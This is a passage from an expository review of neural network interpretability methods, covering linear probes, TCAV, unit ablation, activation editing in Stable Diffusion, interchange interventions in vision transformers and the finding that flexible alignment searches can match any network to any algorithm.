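The frozen ImageNet network came within 2.4 points of a network trained to find objects, but the readout must have learned much of the task itself, because it reached 58.0 per cent even on random weights. When Islam and colleagues tested readouts on photographs repainted with other textures, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7 and 8.5 per cent. The readouts had probably used texture to find the outlines, for instance where fur meets grass, although the unfamiliar style may also have lowered the scores. This objection doesn't apply to the probes of Hermann and colleagues, because they classified shapes in images whose texture gave almost no clue to the shape's category.

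Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of the 2,048 units in the last stage encode each feature, by checking which units respond alike to two images that share only a shape or only a texture. Their estimates were 349 for shape and 692 for texture. These estimates are hard to take literally, because the same method found 276 shape units in a BagNet that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

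Later work supports the finding that a network can encode shape without basing its answer on it. Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the index of image damage, cite both studies for this point. The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues also supports it, since OpenCLIP followed shape more often without further training.

### Sensitivity to a concept direction

A probe only observes activations. To find out whether a concept affects the output, researchers can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a popular version called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. (They are a different group from the one that re-examined the cue-conflict images.)

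To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect images of striped things and random other images, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from one layer's activations. The concept vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For each zebra photograph x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here h is the network's score for "zebra", and its gradient ∇h gives the change in the score for a small change in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S. Any set of images produces some vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

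An approximate check of TCAV used four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each. The word always matched the object for one network and was less reliable for the others. When tested on photographs without words, all four networks still classified cabs accurately, so they had relied mainly on the picture for that class, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, both accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were higher in the networks trained with less reliable words. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and were right 52 per cent of the time about whether the picture or the word mattered more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

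TCAV can still indicate that a network uses a concept it doesn't use. Suppose a layer has one activation for colour, positive for red, and one for shape, positive for squares. The network's score for "square" is four times the colour activation, so the gradient is (4, 0). If the vector for squareness is (0, 1), the sensitivity is correctly zero. But if most of the squares used to find the vector are red, the vector might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 2.4 for every image and the TCAV score is 1, although shape has no effect on the score for "square". Repeating the procedure with new random images would not fix this, because the same red squares would tilt the vector towards red each time.

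The score also depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores as high as one that determines the answer.

### Removing units

In ablation, researchers fix a unit's activation at a constant, often zero, so that it no longer carries information about the input, and then measure how much accuracy the network loses.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to compare networks that memorise with networks that generalise. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then removed more and more units in random order. They measured accuracy on the training images, since no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. They argue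 that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network needs.

The same difference appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Robustness to ablation therefore works like a complexity measure and has the same limitation, because a network that relied on colour could spread the colour signal over many units and withstand ablation well.

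Morcos and colleagues also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average activation of 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing other units. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where most of the negative correlation came from early layers. A unit that detects cats may therefore contribute little to recognizing cats. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as stripes.

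Redundancy is another possible explanation. If two units both signal "square" and either is enough, the network fails only when both are removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that ablating single units can mislead for this reason. It describes a follow-up that confirmed the result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when many units were removed together.

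The result of an ablation also depends on the value at which a unit is fixed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation reduced accuracy more than fixing them at zero. Even a large loss of accuracy shows only that the network needed the unit, not that it used the concept researchers associate with the unit, because the unit may also carry other information.

### Moving an object inside an image generator

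Editing a concept is a more specific test than removing a unit, because researchers can predict what the new output should look like. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion, which turns a text description into an image. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, 15 in this experiment. The version they used was trained on images without any depth information.

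Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images and kept 617 after discarding those with offensive content, visible faults or no depth. Two existing vision models labelled the main object and estimated the depth at each pixel. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the object's location and the depth from Stable Diffusion's activations. They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two regions divided by the sum of their areas.

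The object probe scored 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a randomised copy of the model. The typical error in depth was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the copy. After five steps, when a person would still see mostly noise, the object probe already scored 0.84.

To test whether the model uses the encoded outline, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe decoded the shifted outline from them, then let the model finish the image with the same description and starting noise. The objects in the new images overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original objects. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the error between the intended and actual depth from 1.02 to 0.63.

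The model evidently uses this information to lay out the image, since random damage to the activations would be unlikely to put an object where the researchers wanted it. The evidence that it uses distance is weaker, because the main experiment moved the depth map across the image without making anything nearer or farther. In a few other examples, the researchers inserted a second object and increased its depth, and it appeared farther away, sometimes smaller or blurred. However, their method can also change anything else the probe responds to, including surface features that correlate with depth, such as blur.

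### Swapping one variable between two images

An interchange intervention copies some of a network's activations from its run on one input into its run on another. Suppose researchers think certain activations encode shape. They show the network a red square and replace those activations with the ones from a red circle. If the activations do encode shape and the network uses that information, its answer will change to "circle". If the researchers copied from a blue circle instead, a change would be ambiguous, because the copied activations might encode colour. Copying from a blue square should leave the answer unchanged.

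*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) used such swaps to study how vision transformers judge sameness. In the simpler task, an image shows two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the answer is "same" only if both properties match. The harder task shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 and fine-tuned reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on both tasks.

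Each attention head in a vision transformer moves information between patches of the image, using weights that set how much it takes from each patch. In the first half of the CLIP transformer, most heads moved information within a single object. Around the middle, heads began to link the two objects of a pair, and in the harder task, later heads linked the pairs to each other. Lepori and colleagues call the processing within objects a perceptual stage and the processing between them a relational stage. A transformer trained from scratch on the simpler task did not have both stages, since almost none of its heads moved information within one object.

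Attention weights show where information moves but not what that information is. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search to find the parts of the activations that hold shape and colour. This method rotates the activations into new coordinates and learns which coordinates to swap so that the answer changes as predicted. For example, when the network compares a red square with a red circle, giving the circle a square's shape coordinates should change the answer from "different" to "same".

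In the early layers, swaps could change an object's encoded shape without disturbing its colour, or its colour without disturbing its shape. From layer 5 on, the swaps worked no better than chance. By then, the model had apparently compared the objects and no longer needed their separate properties.

The researchers also gave both objects artificial colours, to test whether the comparison works only for familiar colours. The model often judged sameness correctly when the new colours were sums of familiar colour vectors, and less often when they were mixtures. It failed completely with random vectors. The comparison is therefore more general than a list of memorised pairs, but it does not work for arbitrary properties.

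In the harder task, the model has to judge whether each of two pairs matches, then compare the two judgements. From about layer 5, a linear probe could read almost perfectly whether a pair matched. Lepori and colleagues took the probe's direction for "different" and added it to the activations for a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably changed the final answer as predicted. In deeper layers it did not, although the probe was just as accurate there.

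To test whether this organisation helps, the researchers trained transformers from scratch with extra training goals. One goal rewarded the model for storing shape and colour in separate coordinates, and the other for attending first within objects and then between them. The table shows accuracy on the test images and on new combinations of shape and colour.

| Extra goal | One pair, test | One pair, new combinations | Two pairs, test | Two pairs, new combinations |
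|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task needed both. Separating shape and colour requires labels for them, which the ordinary training did not provide, so some of the improvement may come from the labels. But labels alone can't explain the result for two pairs, where they raised accuracy to only 54.4 per cent without the attention goal.

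### A readable signal that steers nothing

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that researchers often make when they say that a network represents something:

- A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from new data like the probe's training data.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe still reads it correctly after researchers change something in the input that the feature depends on.
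- It is steerable if changing the probe's reading inside the network changes the output as a real change in the input would.

Researchers studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained a probe on the first layer of the model's language component to estimate progress, measured as the share of the task's time remaining. The probe explained 95 per cent of the variation in progress. But when the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's estimate hardly changed, even though the arm was still moving towards the pear. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

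The researchers then trained a new probe on a deeper layer and included examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction but explained only 33 per cent of the variation on ordinary data. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but the evidence is weaker than their definition suggests. They had trained the probe on the same kind of change, so it may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

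For steering, they moved the activations z along the probe's weights w:

new z = z + [(target value − current value) / ‖w‖²] w

If w is (3, 4), for example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the reading by 5. In the experiment, researchers changed the first-layer activations so that the probe's progress reading was 20 per cent further along. Probes on all the later layers still showed the old value, and the robot's movements did not become those of the later stage. Progress was therefore easy to read from the first layer, but changing it there had no detectable effect on behaviour. The experiment covers only one direction in one layer and five demonstrations, so the model may still use progress in another form.

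### Equal accuracy with different internals

Two networks can also produce the same answers in different ways, just as the colour rule and the shape rule agree on most images. Networks can still differ internally even when researchers vary the features independently.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) studied two monkeys that were equally accurate at the same task. On each trial, the monkey had to look at the same side as on the previous trial or at the other side, depending on a cue. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant "stay", and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant "shift".

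The researchers recorded 289 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of one monkey and 262 in the other, and measured CCGP while the cue was visible. In the first monkey, the cue's shape had the highest CCGP and the rule's CCGP was at chance, although an ordinary classifier could decode the rule. This monkey's neurons therefore grouped the cues by appearance. The second monkey's neurons grouped them by the rule they signaled, since the rule had the highest CCGP and shape was at chance.

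These differences led Fascianelli and colleagues to re-examine the monkeys' behaviour. Although the monkeys were equally accurate, the first monkey's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares, while the second monkey's differed between "stay" and "shift".

With two animals, a link between neurons and reaction times could be a coincidence. The researchers therefore trained 80 recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. All had the same design but different starting weights and trial orders, and training stopped when a network got at least 90 per cent of completed trials right. Networks that needed more training tended to have a higher CCGP for the rule relative to shape (a correlation of 0.48). Networks with a higher CCGP for shape tended to have reaction times that depended on shape (0.39). These results are only correlations, because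 the researchers did not change the geometry to see whether reaction times would change too.

Comparing geometries can also exaggerate the importance of a difference. Lampinen and colleagues described a network that classified a simple and a complex feature equally well, although the simple one accounted for much more of the variation in its activations. How much the activations vary with a feature is a poor guide to how much the output depends on it, which is a reason to prefer interventions.

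### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions have a weakness of their own. Distributed alignment search looks for coordinates in which swaps have the predicted effect, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that with enough freedom the search can always succeed. Suppose h is a layer's activation vector and φ is an invertible function that rewrites it in new coordinates. An intervention then produces

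new h = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

The network counts as implementing an algorithm if its answers after such swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict φ to a rotation of the activations, possibly combined with a reflection, but the general definition doesn't require this.

If φ can be any invertible function, it can act as a lookup table. As long as every input has its own activation vector, φ can map each vector to one whose chosen coordinates hold the values the algorithm would compute for that input. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, and φ⁻¹ can map that combination to any activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the match comes from φ, the network need not work anything like the algorithm.

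Sutter and colleagues proved that such a function exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. The set of possible inputs is countable, no layer gives two inputs the same activations, every answer is reachable from every layer, the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and the network solves the task.

In their experiments, the search also succeeded on networks that could not solve the task. One task, much like the harder task of Lepori and colleagues, is to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a flexible φ, over 80 per cent of swaps had the predicted result in a network with random weights. In the trained network, a linear φ worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network makes the comparison, but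 this difference between layers disappeared with a flexible φ.

They found the same in Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. With a flexible φ, the search matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random weights, and largely to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that φ exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the function in their proof an extreme form of overfitting. For one algorithm, which copies the first vector, their search never got much above 50 per cent accuracy, apparently because φ was not flexible enough. But when the search succeeded, the φ it found also worked on inputs left out of training, so testing on new inputs does not remove the problem.

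Restricting φ to linear functions makes the test informative again. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible φ gave a nearly perfect match from the start, while a linear φ came close to one only once the model was fully trained. Lepori and colleagues also used linear searches, and their swaps failed in later layers and with random vectors, so their method could not produce just any result they looked for.

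A linear search assumes that a network stores each variable in its own linear part of the activations. If the network stores a variable in another way, the search can fail even though the network uses that variable. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes could read a piece's ownership well but not its colour, so a linear swap of colour might fail where a swap of ownership would succeed.

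Slightly more flexible functions would catch more of these cases, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. They compare this problem to the unresolved debate about powerful probes. Researchers can at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. This is worth doing even with a linear φ, because such methods scored above chance on random networks in earlier studies that Sutter and colleagues cite.
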